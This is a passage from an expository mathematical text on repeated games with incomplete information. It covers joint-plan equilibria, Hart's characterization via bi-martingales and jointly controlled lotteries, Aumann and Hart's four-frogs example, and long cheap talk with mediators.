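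A plan that reveals part of the information does work. Type L always sends message 1, and type R sends message 1 or message 2 with equal probability. After message 1, player 2 considers the two states equally likely and is indifferent between the columns. The players agree that player 1 will alternate between Top and Bottom and that player 2 will play l in every fourth period. Both types then average 1, half of it from the rows and half from player 2's choice of l. After message 2, player 2 is sure that the state is R, and the players play Bottom and r forever. Type R also gets 1 this way, so he is indifferent between the messages, while type L would get 0 from message 2. Player 1's payoffs are a = (1, 1), the least that his two types would accept, and player 2 expects β = 2/3.

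Since player 1 has nothing to tell except the state, one would expect that two messages are always enough when there are two states. Hart shows that this is wrong. In his example, player 1's row doesn't matter. He gets 0 if player 2 chooses one of the first three columns and −1 if player 2 chooses one of the other four. Player 2's payoffs are:

| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
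| **State 1** | 0 | 4 | −5 | −9 | −3 | 3 | 6 |
| **State 2** | 0 | −5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | −3 | −9 |

A plan that gives player 1 a payoff of 0 in both states can use only columns 1 to 3. Player 2 accepts column 1 only if he gives state 1 a probability of exactly 1/2, column 2 only at 2/3 and column 3 only at 1/3. His expected payoffs from these columns are 0, 1 and 1. If the two states are equally likely at the start, a plan with three messages that lead to columns 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 gives him 1/2, and no plan with two messages gives both players the same payoffs. But if the players drop the message that leads to column 1, player 2's payoff rises to 1 and player 1 loses nothing. In general, no joint plan needs more than |K| + 1 messages, where |K| is the number of states, and |K| messages are enough for any plan that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the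 other.

### Why an equilibrium joint plan always exists

Sorin proved in 1983 that a joint-plan equilibrium always exists when there are two states, and Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk extended this in 1995 to any finite number of states.

For any belief r that player 2 might hold and any single choice of weights q, it is easy to find a pattern that player 2 accepts and that meets condition 3 at that q. Player 1 repeats the mixed move that secures u(q) in the game with matrix A(q), and player 2 repeats the one that secures v(r) in the game with matrix B(r). Player 2 then gets at least v(r), which is at least vex v(r), and player 1's payoffs, weighted by q, add up to at least u(q). But the same pattern has to meet condition 3 at every q. In the second-to-last game, at a belief of 1/3, "always Top and r" satisfies type L and "always Bottom and r" satisfies type R, but no pattern satisfies both.

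With two states, player 2's belief is a single number, so we can search for a plan by varying it. If no silent plan works at the prior, we lower the belief until one does, then return to the prior and raise the belief until one does. The searches end at 0 and 1 at the latest, since only one type is left to satisfy there. The prior lies between the two beliefs we find, so by the splitting lemma player 1 can produce them with two messages. We still have to show that the patterns after these messages can satisfy condition 2.

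This follows from the shape of u. Silence fails when every pattern that player 2 accepts leaves player 1 short of cav u(q) at some q. By the easy part of the argument, such a q must lie in a dip of u, where u(q) is less than cav u(q). A straight line bridges the dip, and its heights at the two points where the state is certain form a target vector for player 1. Different dips have different targets, but the dips are separate, so a belief that changes gradually can't pass directly from one to another. The same target therefore applies at both ends of the search. At each end, some acceptable pattern gives every type that player 2 still considers possible exactly its target, and gives a type he has ruled out at most its target, as condition 2 requires. In our example, u(q) is the larger of q and 1 − q. Its only dip lies between 0 and 1 and is bridged by a flat line at height 1, so the target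 is (1, 1). Starting from 1/3, the search stops at 0 and at 1/2, the two posteriors of the plan above.

With three states, the possible beliefs fill a triangle, and we can move away from the prior in infinitely many directions. The beliefs at which the search stops can form a closed curve around the prior, and the target can vary continuously along it. Two stopping points on opposite sides of the prior will usually have different targets, so we can't choose them arbitrarily.

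A simpler problem shows why a good choice might exist. Suppose the temperature varies continuously along the edge of a disc, and pick any point inside. Some line through this point meets the edge at two places with the same temperature. As a line through the point turns 180 degrees, its two ends swap places, so the difference between their temperatures changes sign and must be zero at some angle. Schick, Spież and colleagues (2007), in *A parameterized version of the Borsuk-Ulam theorem*, prove a general version for n-dimensional regions with n − 1 numbers at each boundary point.

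The 1995 theorem is of this type, but it has to allow for several acceptable payoff vectors at each belief. Renault gives a simplified form. Let C be a closed and bounded region of n-dimensional space, x a point in it, and Y a finite union of flat spaces of dimension n − 1. Suppose a rule F assigns to each point of C a non-empty convex set of points in Y and has a closed graph, so that limits of assigned points are again assigned points. Then some points on the boundary of C have x as a weighted average and share a common y in their sets. In the game, x represents the prior, C the region around it where silence fails, the boundary points the posteriors after the different messages, and y the target vector that all these messages must share. With two states, n is 1, so Y is a finite set of points, and F can't jump from one to another within an interval.

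The proof for larger n needs algebraic topology. According to Simon and colleagues, the theorem neither implies the Borsuk-Ulam theorem nor follows from it.

### When the first few periods count

In Neyman's variant of the game, the first few periods have some weight of their own in the total payoff, so sending messages in those periods now affects players' payoffs. An equilibrium still exists, but the proof needs a new notion of deviation.

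Suppose only the first period has extra weight. A natural approach is to calculate player 1's payoff from each mixed strategy in that period, including the effect of the beliefs it creates, and let him choose the best one. These payoffs need not be concave in the strategy, and games without concave payoffs can lack an equilibrium. This is another reason Simon and colleagues at first expected no equilibrium here.

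They then realised that this is the wrong way to model a deviation, because if player 1 secretly changes the odds of each move, player 2 still interprets each move the same way. An equilibrium therefore requires only that, with these interpretations fixed, all the moves a type uses are worth the same to it and no other move is worth more. They call this a myopic equilibrium.

Their example is a voter who is embarrassed by the candidate he prefers. If his friends think he will vote for this candidate with probability p, that vote is worth 1 − 5p to him, and a vote for the rival is worth 0. If he could commit to a value of p, he would choose 1/10, which maximises his expected payoff p(1 − 5p). But when his friends expect 1/10, a vote for his favourite is worth 1/2, more than a vote for the rival, so he would not keep to 1/10 without that commitment. The myopic equilibrium is p = 1/5, where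 both votes are worth 0.

A myopic equilibrium exists whenever the payoffs to the separate moves depend continuously on the whole strategy, and a version of this result covers sets of payoffs. Simon and colleagues apply that version by assigning a set of payoffs to each belief that player 2 might hold after the weighted periods. The set contains the payoffs from joint plan equilibria at that belief, together with lotteries between them, and the 1995 theorem ensures that it is never empty. If a never-ending discounted stream of payoffs is added to the long-run average, approximate equilibria exist, but Simon and colleagues did not know whether exact ones do.

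### When players see only signals

A firm may see its own sales but not the prices its rival offers to customers. After each period in the general model, each player receives a signal that may depend on both players' moves and on the state. This complicates joint plans in two ways. First, players can't punish a deviation that doesn't change the signals, so the agreed pattern has to make such deviations unprofitable without the threat of punishment. Second, if signals depend on the state, player 2 may learn about it even if player 1 plays the same way in every state.

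Renault dealt with the first difficulty in *On two-player repeated games with lack of information on one side* (2000), which proves that an equilibrium joint plan exists if the signals do not depend on the state. Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk (2002) extended this to games where signals may depend on the state, as long as player 1 can send player 2 distinguishable signals that reveal nothing about the state. Their *Equilibria in a class of games and topological results implying their existence* (2008) widens the setting further to principal-agent problems, in which one party relies on another who is better informed.

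In the remaining games, player 1 cannot communicate so freely. For example, he may be able to prove that the state belongs to some set without revealing anything more, and each such proof leads to a smaller game with its own equilibria. Schick and colleagues conjecture that an equilibrium exists for all signals. They reduce the conjecture to two topological statements, one of which they believed they could prove. They also remark that any such game can be converted into one that the 2002 theorem covers, with essentially the same payoffs, and that economists may therefore not need the general result. Renault still listed the general case as open in 2018.

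### When neither player knows the state

Two companies may drill in the same oil field without either knowing how much oil it holds. Neyman and Sorin (1998), in *Equilibria in repeated games of incomplete information*, study games in which neither player knows the state and both see the same signal after each period, which reveals the moves and may also carry information about the state. Neither player has private information, so there are no messages to send or lie about. The players learn together by experimenting, and each can influence how much they learn.

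One of their examples has a single player and two equally likely states. Top gives a payoff of −10 in either state, but it also produces a signal about the state that is right two times out of three. Middle gives 4 in one state and 0 in the other, and Bottom does the reverse. If the player never plays Top, his expected payoff is only 2 per period. But he can play Top in periods 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and in the other periods choose whichever of Middle and Bottom the signals favor. He eventually becomes almost certain of the state, while the share of periods he spends on Top approaches zero, so his long-run average payoff is 4.

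Neyman and Sorin prove existence for two players by induction on the number of states. As long as no state is nearly ruled out, each play of an informative pair of moves shifts the common posterior by some minimum amount on average. Because the posterior is a martingale, it can't keep shifting this much, so after some fixed number of informative plays the players have very probably come close to ruling out a state. From then on, they can follow an equilibrium of a game with fewer states.

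The rest of the proof works backwards from the Mth informative play. Before each informative play, the players are in an auxiliary game. An uninformative pair of moves gives the average of the payoff matrices at the current posterior, and an informative pair ends the auxiliary game with the payoffs already worked out for the next step. Koos Vrieze and Frank Thuijsman had shown in 1989 that two-player games of this type have approximate equilibria, so the theorem also guarantees only approximate equilibria. For every ε > 0 there are strategies from which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating in any sufficiently long game, but exactly optimal strategies may not exist.

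The induction relies on both players having the same posterior at all times. If each player knows something the other does not, an equilibrium may not exist, even in a zero-sum game.

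## Which payoffs can be reached in equilibrium?

In a joint plan, player 1 sends one message and the players then settle into a fixed pattern of moves. As Forges recounts, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns had found more complicated equilibria by 1968, with payoffs that players can reach only if player 1 reveals information in two separate stages. They left open what the full set of equilibrium payoffs is. Hart (1985) answered that question in *Nonzero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, the published version of the 1982 report.

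### A lottery that neither player can bias

Consider again the game with states L and R, in which only player 2's action affects the payoffs. At even odds, the revealing plan gives a = (2, 2) and β = 4, and the silent plan gives a = (1, 1) and β = 3. Suppose the players want to toss a coin to decide which plan to follow. They can't leave the toss to player 1, because both of his types prefer the revealing plan and would always report the result that leads to it. Player 2 would do the same, since he gets 4 from one plan and 3 from the other. (In other games each player would cheat in favour of a different plan.)

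Aumann, Maschler and Stearns solved this problem with a jointly controlled lottery. In the first period, player 1 plays Top or Bottom with probability 1/2 each, and at the same time player 2 plays l or r with probability 1/2 each. The two moves together determine the plan:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | revealing plan | silent plan |
| **Bottom** | silent plan | revealing plan |

Suppose player 1 cheats and plays Top with probability x. Player 2 still plays l half the time, so the probability of the revealing plan is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. By the same calculation, player 2 can't change the odds either. Hart compares the method to a children's game in which two players show one or two fingers at the same time and the result depends on whether the numbers match. He considers this better than tossing a coin, because one of the players might know that the coin is counterfeit.

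The moves have to be simultaneous, because a player who moved second could choose the result. Player 1 might also try to use his knowledge of the state, for example by playing Top in state L and Bottom in state R. The odds would still be even in each state, and player 2 wouldn't change his belief, since he expects the row to carry no information. If player 2 plays m instead of l or r, player 1 sees this at once and can punish him.

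To get probabilities other than 1/2, the players can repeat the fair lottery. Suppose they want to choose the revealing plan with probability 2/3. They play until their moves match for the first time, and they follow the revealing plan if this happens in an odd-numbered period. The probability that it does is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. The procedure takes two periods on average and has no effect on long-run payoffs. The binary expansion of any other probability gives a similar rule.

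### A payoff that no joint plan gives

Under the fair lottery, if the first moves match, player 1 reveals the state in period 2, and player 2 plays l or r accordingly from then on. If they don't match, player 1's later moves carry no information and player 2 plays m forever. Each continuation is an equilibrium, and neither player can change the odds of reaching it, so the whole arrangement is also an equilibrium. The expected payoffs are a = (1.5, 1.5) for the two types of player 1 and β = 3.5 for player 2.

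No joint plan gives player 1 the payoffs (1.5, 1.5). The payoffs of the two types add up to 2 whichever action player 2 takes (2 + 0 for l, 1 + 1 for m and 0 + 2 for r), so they also add up to 2 for any pattern of actions. Suppose a joint plan gave each type 1.5. If both types sent the same message with positive probability, the pattern after it would have to give each of them exactly 1.5, which is impossible because these payoffs add up to 3. So the two types never send the same message, and the plan is fully revealing. But a fully revealing plan gives each type 2, which contradicts the assumption.

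By changing the odds of the lottery, the players can reach a = (1 + λ, 1 + λ) and β = 3 + λ for any λ between 0 and 1.

### Hart's theorem

In this equilibrium, the players first hold a lottery and then player 1 may send a message. In longer sequences, the players could hold another lottery after the message, player 1 could reveal a little more, and so on. Hart proved that these two kinds of step are enough to produce every equilibrium payoff.

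We first need to know where such a sequence can end. Let G be the set of triples (a, β, p) for which there is a pattern γ of moves such that

1. β = B(p)(γ);
2. a^k = A^k(γ) for every state k with p^k > 0, and a^k ≥ A^k(γ) for every state with p^k = 0;
3. q·a ≥ u(q) for every probability vector q;
4. β ≥ vex v(p).

When player 2's current belief is p, these are the payoffs of equilibria in which player 1 reveals nothing more. All payoffs in the triple must also lie between −M and M, where M is the largest absolute value of any payoff in the stage games.

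The inequality in condition 2 allows a type that player 2 has ruled out to be assigned a higher payoff than it would actually get. Suppose player 1 has revealed that the state is L, and player 2 now plays l forever. Type R would get 0 from this, but G contains the triple with a = (2, 2), β = 4 and probability 1 on L. The second coordinate of a is the payoff type R could have got by telling the truth, and the inequality ensures that he would not have gained by pretending to be type L.

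Next, consider a random process (a_n, β_n, p_n) with these properties:

- It starts at a given point (a, β, p).
- Each of its three parts is a martingale.
- At every step, either a or p stays fixed.
- With probability 1, it converges to a point in G.

Convergence itself is automatic, because a bounded martingale always converges. The last condition only restricts where the process may end.

Hart's theorem is that (a, β) is an equilibrium payoff of the repeated game with prior p if and only if such a process starts at (a, β, p). Hart writes G* for the set of all these starting points. If we leave out β, the process is a bi-martingale (later authors also use the word "dimartingale"). For the equilibrium with the fair lottery, the process takes the following values, with p as the probability of state L:

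| Point in the play | Probability | a | β | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 3.5 | 1/2 |
| First moves match | 1/2 | (2, 2) | 4 | 1/2 |
| First moves differ | 1/2 | (1, 1) | 3 | 1/2 |
| Match, then player 1 reveals L | 1/4 | (2, 2) | 4 | 1 |
| Match, then player 1 reveals R | 1/4 | (2, 2) | 4 | 0 |

The lottery changes a but not p, and the message changes p but not a.

The theorem requires that a and p never move in the same step because player 1 can lie. In the game where player 1 wants his row to fit the state and also wants player 2 to play l, full revelation is not an equilibrium, because type R would gain by sending "L" instead of "R". A process describing full revelation would have to move a and p in the same step. If we allowed this, the theorem would give every weighted average of points in G, including payoffs that require player 1 to tell the truth against his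 own interest.

β has no such restriction. Player 2 doesn't choose the message, so β can rise or fall after it. In the partly revealing plan for the same game, β starts at 2/3 and moves to 1/2 after one message and to 1 after the other, while a stays at (1, 1).

A joint plan is a process with a single step, in which p changes and a stays fixed. A single lottery followed by silence adds nothing to silence alone, because players with two acceptable patterns at the same belief can mix them by following each for the right share of the time. The lottery matters in our example because player 1 sends a message after one result and not after the other.

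### From an equilibrium to a process

To prove the theorem, we have to show that every equilibrium generates such a process and that every such process leads to an equilibrium.

We can split each period of any equilibrium into two half-steps by supposing that player 1 moves first and player 2 then moves without seeing player 1's move. This makes no difference to the players. After each half-step, we record player 2's posterior and the long-run payoffs that player 2 and each type of player 1 can expect. For now, we assume that the frequencies with which the players use each pair of moves always converge.

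When player 1 moves, p may change, but a stays fixed. If type k plays both Top and Bottom with positive probability, both must give him the same expected payoff, just as all the messages a type sends in a joint plan must. That payoff equals the one he expected before he moved.

When player 2 moves, a may change, but p stays fixed, since his move can't depend on the state. Some columns may lead to better continuations for player 1 than others, but on average each type of player 1 gets what he expected before player 2 moved.

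A jointly controlled lottery also fits this description. After player 1 plays Top, the chance of a match is still 1/2, so a is still (1.5, 1.5). It changes to (2, 2) or (1, 1) only when player 2's column determines whether there is a match.

Player 2's posterior eventually almost stops changing. From then on, player 1's play hardly depends on the state, and the players' payoffs are close to those from some non-revealing pattern γ. Both players' payoffs must remain individually rational after every history that can occur. For example, if player 2's expected payoff fell below vex v at his current posterior, he could switch to a strategy that guarantees him at least that much. The limit of the process is therefore in G.

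The argument so far leaves out the rows that a type never plays in equilibrium. In the revealing plan, type R can get 2. But if he plays Top, player 2's posterior jumps to certainty that the state is L, and the most type R can still get drops to 0. So a now seems to move together with p.

Hart fixes this by adding every such loss back. Type R's entry after Top becomes 0 + 2 = 2, which is the made-up payoff that condition 2 of G allows. We still have to show that the additions are zero in the states player 2 considers possible at the end. Since a and p never change at the same time, the weighted sum Σ p_n^k a_n^k is also a martingale. It starts at player 1's expected payoff, so its final value can't on average exceed what player 1 really earns. The adjusted payoffs are never smaller than the real ones, so the two must be equal in every state that still has positive probability.

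Hart also cannot assume that long-run frequencies converge, so he replaces the ordinary limit with a Banach limit, which assigns a number to every bounded sequence. This number equals the ordinary limit if there is one, and otherwise lies between the lowest and highest values that the sequence keeps coming close to.

### From a process to an equilibrium

Suppose a process starts at (a, β, p) and ends in G. We can split its steps so that each one has exactly two equally likely results. If a step has more than two results, the players can narrow them down in several stages. If the odds are uneven, they can use repeated fair trials, as in the lottery above.

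The players then follow the process step by step:

- If a step moves p, player 1 sends a message, using the odds that the splitting lemma prescribes for each state.
- If a step moves a, the players hold a jointly controlled lottery.

If the process is certain to end within, say, ten steps, the players can complete it in the first ten periods and then follow the final pattern forever. But some processes have no such limit, so the players need a way to earn the right payoffs while they are still communicating. Hart lets them communicate only in periods 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, the factorials n! = 1 × 2 × … × n. Only nine of these periods fall in the first million.

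Between periods (n − 1)! and n!, both players repeat a fixed cycle of length n that approximates the average of the final patterns still possible. The approximation improves as n grows. The intervals also lengthen so quickly that a player's average payoff depends almost entirely on the cycles used in the last one or two intervals. For example, the periods after 120 make up five sixths of the first 720. As n grows, these cycles approach the final pattern.

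We now check that neither player wants to deviate. Player 1 gains nothing by lying in a message, because a is the same after both messages, and neither player can affect the odds of a lottery. Visible deviations are punished as in a joint plan, except that the punishment levels now depend on the current point of the process. They are a_n^k for each type k of player 1 and vex v(p_n) for player 2.

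These punishments must be strong enough at every step. The definition of G requires individual rationality only at the end, but this implies it at every earlier step. The vector a_n is an average of the final vectors that are still possible. Each of them satisfies q·a ≥ u(q) for all q, so a_n does too. For player 2, β_n is an average of final payoffs, each of which is at least vex v at the final posterior. Since vex v is convex, this average is at least vex v(p_n), so player 2 can't gain by leaving the plan.

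Player 1 can't gain by waiting for a favourable lottery result before he deviates. After such a result, player 2's punishment is milder by the same amount, because it holds player 1 only to the new a_n. Until he deviates, his payoff vector changes only through lotteries that he can't influence. For him this is a fair game, and no rule for quitting a fair game with bounded stakes raises its expected value. So type k can't expect more than a^k, whatever he plans to do. The same reasoning applies to player 2 and β_n.

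Hart shows that in long finite games a player can gain only a little by deviating, and that the same bound holds for all deviations. The strategies therefore form a uniform equilibrium. Together with the first half of the proof, this shows that plain and uniform equilibria have the same payoffs. Hart knew of no direct proof of this result.

The result does not require infinite repetition. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) characterizes the equilibrium payoffs of games played only once, after a conversation that can last as long as the players like. Forges explains that the same kind of process describes these payoffs, with messages and lotteries taking place in the conversation.

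### Finding the payoffs of a particular game

The theorem characterizes the equilibrium payoffs but doesn't prove that any exist. That would require showing that, for every prior, at least one suitable process starts there. Renault remarks that the theorem "unfortunately has not led to a proof of existence". Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk instead proved existence by looking only for joint plans.

Computing the set of equilibrium payoffs is also hard. One process is enough to show that (a, β) is an equilibrium payoff, but to show that it is not, we must rule out processes of every length. We can sometimes do this with a suitable function. Suppose f(a, β, p) is continuous, convex in (a, β) when p is fixed, and convex in (β, p) when a is fixed. Only one of a and p moves at each step, so the expected value of f never falls along the process. If f is at most 0 on all of G, then no process can start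 at a point where f is positive.

In the game with states L and R, we can use this to find every equilibrium payoff at even odds. Write p for the probability of L, and let f be the product of two factors:

f = max(a^L − a^R, 0) × max(3/4 − p, 0).

This function is convex in a with p fixed, and convex in p with a fixed. It is also zero on G. If p is at least 3/4, the second factor is zero. If p is less than 3/4, player 2 is willing to play only m or r, so type L gets no more than type R and the first factor is zero. (When player 2 is certain of R, type L's payoff is hypothetical, but we never need to set it above 2, because no type ever actually earns more than 2.) So in every equilibrium with p < 3/4, type L gets no more than type R. By symmetry, if p > 1/4, type R gets no more than type L.

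Both types therefore get the same payoff at even odds. Their payoffs must also stay equal throughout the process, because at least one of the two inequalities holds at every belief, so a lottery can't favour type L after one result and type R after the other. The process can end only at points of G where the two types get the same payoff, which are a = (1, 1) with β = 3 and a = (2, 2) with β = 4. Lotteries between the silent plan and the revealing plan therefore give all the equilibrium payoffs at even odds.

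We could do this because the game is so small. In general there is no recipe for finding the right functions. Renault describes a 1986 theorem by Aumann and Hart that characterizes G* using such functions, but these functions need only be defined on the set we are trying to find. According to Forges, the general problem is no simpler even in games where player 1's moves don't affect the payoffs.

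The problem becomes simpler in those games if the players observe private signals before play begins. These signals may be correlated with each other but must not depend on the state. Forges showed in 1985 that the players can then reach exactly the payoffs they could reach in a single play with a mediator, who asks player 1 for the state and recommends an action to player 2. A finite list of linear inequalities describes these payoffs. The inequalities ensure that player 1 wants to tell the truth and that player 2 wants to follow the recommendation.

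For example, suppose the mediator in our game recommends l with probability 0.9 and m with probability 0.1 if player 1 reports L. If player 1 reports R, the mediator recommends r with probability 0.8 and m with probability 0.2. When player 2 hears "m", he gives state L probability 1/3, and m is his best action. The payoffs are a = (1.9, 1.8) and β = 3.85. Since the two types get different payoffs, no equilibrium without the signals can give this result. Player 1 would have to choose the message that leads to m himself, and type L would never do so if another message led to l.

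## How many rounds of communication can an equilibrium need?

Hart's theorem describes every equilibrium payoff as the starting point of a process that moves either player 1's payoff vector a or player 2's belief p at each step, but never both. A message moves p, and a jointly controlled lottery moves a. The theorem sets no limit on the number of steps. Aumann and Hart studied these processes geometrically in 1986 to find out whether long ones can achieve more than short ones.

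### Moving one coordinate at a time

If we replace a and p with two numbers x and y, the process moves around a square. Each step must be horizontal or vertical, the expected position after each step must equal the position before it, and the process must end in a given set A. The question is which points it can start from.

In an example from Renault, A consists of the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). From (1/2, 0), one horizontal step leads to (0, 0) or (1, 0) with equal odds. Similarly, the process can start anywhere on the two edges that meet at (0, 0). If it could also move diagonally, it could start anywhere in the triangle, such as at (1/3, 1/3), the average of the three points.

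Without diagonal moves, the process can end in A only if it starts on one of the two edges. Each step leaves the expected value of the product xy unchanged, because one factor stays fixed while the other keeps its average. A process that started at (1/3, 1/3) would therefore have to end with an average product of 1/9, but the product is 0 at all three points of A.

A set is bi-convex if it contains the segment between any two of its points that lie on the same horizontal or vertical line. The bi-convex hull of A is the smallest bi-convex set containing A. It consists of the points from which the process can reach A within some fixed number of steps. Joining points of A that lie on such a line gives the starting points for one step, joining those in the same way gives the starting points for two, and so on. In the example, the hull is the two edges. Aumann and Hart found a case where the hull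 doesn't contain every possible starting point.

### The four frogs

Their counterexample, the "four frogs", has four end points: v₁ = (1/3, 0), v₂ = (0, 2/3), v₃ = (2/3, 1) and v₄ = (1, 1/3). No two of them share a coordinate, so there are no segments to add, and the bi-convex hull is just the four points. Yet the process can also start at any corner of a smaller square inside, if it follows these rules:

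| Present point | Stop here with probability 1/2 | Otherwise go on to | What moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ = (1/3, 1/3) | v₁ = (1/3, 0) | w₂ | y |
| w₂ = (1/3, 2/3) | v₂ = (0, 2/3) | w₃ | x |
| w₃ = (2/3, 2/3) | v₃ = (2/3, 1) | w₄ | y |
| w₄ = (2/3, 1/3) | v₄ = (1, 1/3) | w₁ | x |

Each step preserves the average. From w₁, for example, y moves to 0 or 2/3, which average 1/3, and from w₃ it moves to 1 or 1/3, which average 2/3. The process stops with probability 1/2 at every step, so the chance that it is still moving after n steps is 2⁻ⁿ. It takes two steps on average, and fewer than one run in a million lasts more than 20 steps. If it starts at w₁, it ends at v₁, v₂, v₃ and v₄ with probabilities 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and their weighted average is again (1/3, 1/3).

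Still, no process with a fixed maximum length can start at w₁. Suppose it always had to stop by step 20. Step 20 could lead only to end points that all lie on one horizontal or vertical line. No such line contains two end points, so step 20 can't move the process, which must have stopped by step 19. The same argument rules out step 19, then step 18, and so on back to the start. A known last period rules out cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma in much the same way.

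To read this as a conversation, let x be player 1's payoff and y the probability that player 2 gives to some state. At w₁, player 1 sends a message that either lowers the probability to 0 and ends the conversation or raises it to 2/3. If it rises, the players hold a lottery that either lowers player 1's payoff to 0 and ends the conversation or raises it to 2/3, and they continue like this. A deadline would make little practical difference here. Every lottery ends the conversation half the time whatever either player does, so even a player 1 who always kept talking would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting past 20 lotteries. A late deadline would still leave a tiny gain from deviating, which an exact equilibrium doesn't allow.

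### Which starting points are possible?

We ruled out the inside of the triangle with the function xy. Any bi-convex function, meaning one that is convex in x when y is fixed and in y when x is fixed, can rule out points in this way, as one did in the game with states L and R. The process can't start at a point where such a function is larger than it is anywhere on A.

For the four frogs, take

f(x, y) = max(1/3 − x, 0) × |y − 2/3|.

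This function is zero at all four end points, because only v₂ has x below 1/3, and its y is 2/3. It is positive everywhere to the left of x = 1/3 except on the line y = 2/3, so any starting point on that side must be on the segment from v₂ to w₂. Three similar functions restrict the other sides in the same way. This leaves the inner square, including its interior, and the four arms that connect it to the end points. The process can start at any of these points, because every point on an arm or an edge of the square lies between two points we already know to work, and every interior point lies between two points on the edges.

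Aumann and Hart's separation theorem shows the limits of this method. Let A be closed, and let B be a bi-convex set that contains it. We can separate a point of B from A if some bounded bi-convex function on B, continuous on A, is greater at that point than its supremum on A. The theorem is that the set of possible starting points is the largest such B in which we can't separate any point from A.

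In principle, we can find the set by starting with the whole square, deleting every point that we can separate, and repeating this on what remains until there is nothing left to delete. One round was enough for the four frogs, but in other cases a second round may delete more points. Functions have to be convex along fewer segments on the smaller set, so more of them may count as bi-convex.

### Games that need long conversations

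It isn't obvious that real games have end points like these. We begin with a game that needs only two messages. It adds a state Z and an action z to the earlier game with states L and R, where only player 2's action affects the payoffs. The prior probabilities are 0.2 for L, 0.2 for R and 0.6 for Z.

| | l | m | r | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **State L** | 2, 4 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **State R** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 0, 0 |
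| **State Z** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 4 |

If player 1 always revealed the state at once, type Z would get 2, but he could get 3 by claiming the state was L. The players can deal with this in three steps.

1. Player 1 says whether the state is Z. If it is, player 2 plays z forever.
2. If not, the players hold a lottery. With probability 1/3 the conversation ends and player 2 plays m forever.
3. With probability 2/3 it continues, player 1 says whether the state is L or R, and player 2 plays l or r.

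If type Z lies in step 1, he gets 3 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. This averages 2, the same as he gets by telling the truth. Types L and R each expect 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3. The lottery has to come after the first message, because type Z would lie if he already knew the conversation would continue.

No joint plan gives types L and R 5/3 each, because none gives them more than 2 in total. If one did, L and R could never send the same message, since no action gives them more than 2 together. Each must also get more than 0, so player 2 must sometimes play l after any message from type L, and r after any message from type R. Type Z would get more than 2 by copying such a message, so he would never admit that the state is Z. But player 2 plays l only if he considers L at least as likely as Z, and r only if he considers R at least as likely as Z. Summed over all messages, this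 would make L and R together at least as likely as Z, but their probabilities add up to only 0.4. A lottery between joint plans can't give them 5/3 each either, because it only averages the plans' payoffs.

In 1984 Françoise Forges published two more examples in which player 1's moves don't affect payoffs. In the first, every type of player 1 does better with two rounds of messages than with any single message. The second reproduces the four frogs, so the players can reach some equilibrium payoffs only if the number of rounds has no fixed limit.

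Aumann suggested giving the second example a concrete meaning, and Forges (1990), in *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example*, made it a conversation between a job applicant and an employer, who decides whether to hire him and for which position. The applicant privately knows which mix of tasks he likes, not how able he is. Forges later wrote that every type of applicant does far better when the conversation has no deadline. In 2002, Robert Simon found a variant in which the employer gains too. All these conversations end with probability 1, and as of 2019 nobody had found a game in which the players needed to talk forever.

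### Talking before a single decision

The employer decides only once, so repetition isn't essential. Aumann and Hart's 2003 theorem covers long cheap talk, which is non-binding conversation before a single play that doesn't itself affect payoffs. The theorem applies to any finite two-person game in which one side is better informed, even if both players' actions affect the payoffs. Unlike in Hart's theorem, a process must end at an equilibrium of the one-shot game, given player 2's belief at that point, because there are no later periods in which to punish a deviation.

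This makes existence easy to prove, since a finite one-shot game has an equilibrium at every belief and the players can ignore all messages. The players must be able to speak at the same time to hold jointly controlled lotteries. The theorem also allows players to act after a conversation that never ends, which Forges considers hard to justify.

In *Straight Talk*, Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017) remark that most economists find long cheap talk "admirable, but knife-edge". They therefore looked for it in the standard economic model of communication, by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In this model, a number θ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and only player 1 sees it. Player 2 wants his action to equal θ, while player 1 wants it to equal θ + b. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and his ideal.

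If b is greater than 1/4, a single message conveys nothing. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2004 that a longer conversation can still convey information for b up to 1/√8, or about 0.35. This conversation resembles our example with state Z. Player 1 first says whether θ is in a middle range. If it isn't, a lottery determines whether he also says if θ is low or high.

For b = 0.3, for example, the middle range can run from 0.05 to about 0.96, and the lottery then ends the conversation with probability 0.86. Player 2's expected loss is about 0.080, compared with 0.083 if he learns nothing. The gain is small, though this is only one of many such equilibria.

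Chen and colleagues study "straight talk", in which a conversation ends at any stage if one of two messages is sent or one of two lottery results comes up. For b between 1/8 and 1/√8, they find that an additional round always improves on the best straight-talk equilibrium they can construct, however many rounds there already are. This makes the need for long conversations look less like an artefact of contrived games. However, the payoffs approach those of an unlimited conversation as the number of rounds grows, so players lose little from a distant deadline. In Forges's job market, by contrast, any deadline causes a substantial loss.

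### What a mediator adds

In the game with states L and R, a mediator made new payoffs possible. *An approach to communication equilibria* (Forges, 1986) studies such communication equilibria, in which each player does best by reporting honestly to the mediator and following the mediator's recommendation. In a correlated equilibrium, which Aumann introduced in 1974, the players rely instead on private signals they receive before play.

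Forges illustrates both with a game by Andrés Salamanca. State 1 has probability 2/5, and again only player 2's action matters.

| | j₁ | j₂ | j₃ | j₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, in either state** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| **Player 2, in state 1** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **Player 2, in state 2** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Player 2's best action depends on the probability he assigns to state 1. It is j₁ below 1/4, j₂ between 1/4 and 1/2, j₃ between 1/2 and 3/4, and j₄ above 3/4. If player 1 says nothing, player 2 chooses j₂ and player 1 gets 0.

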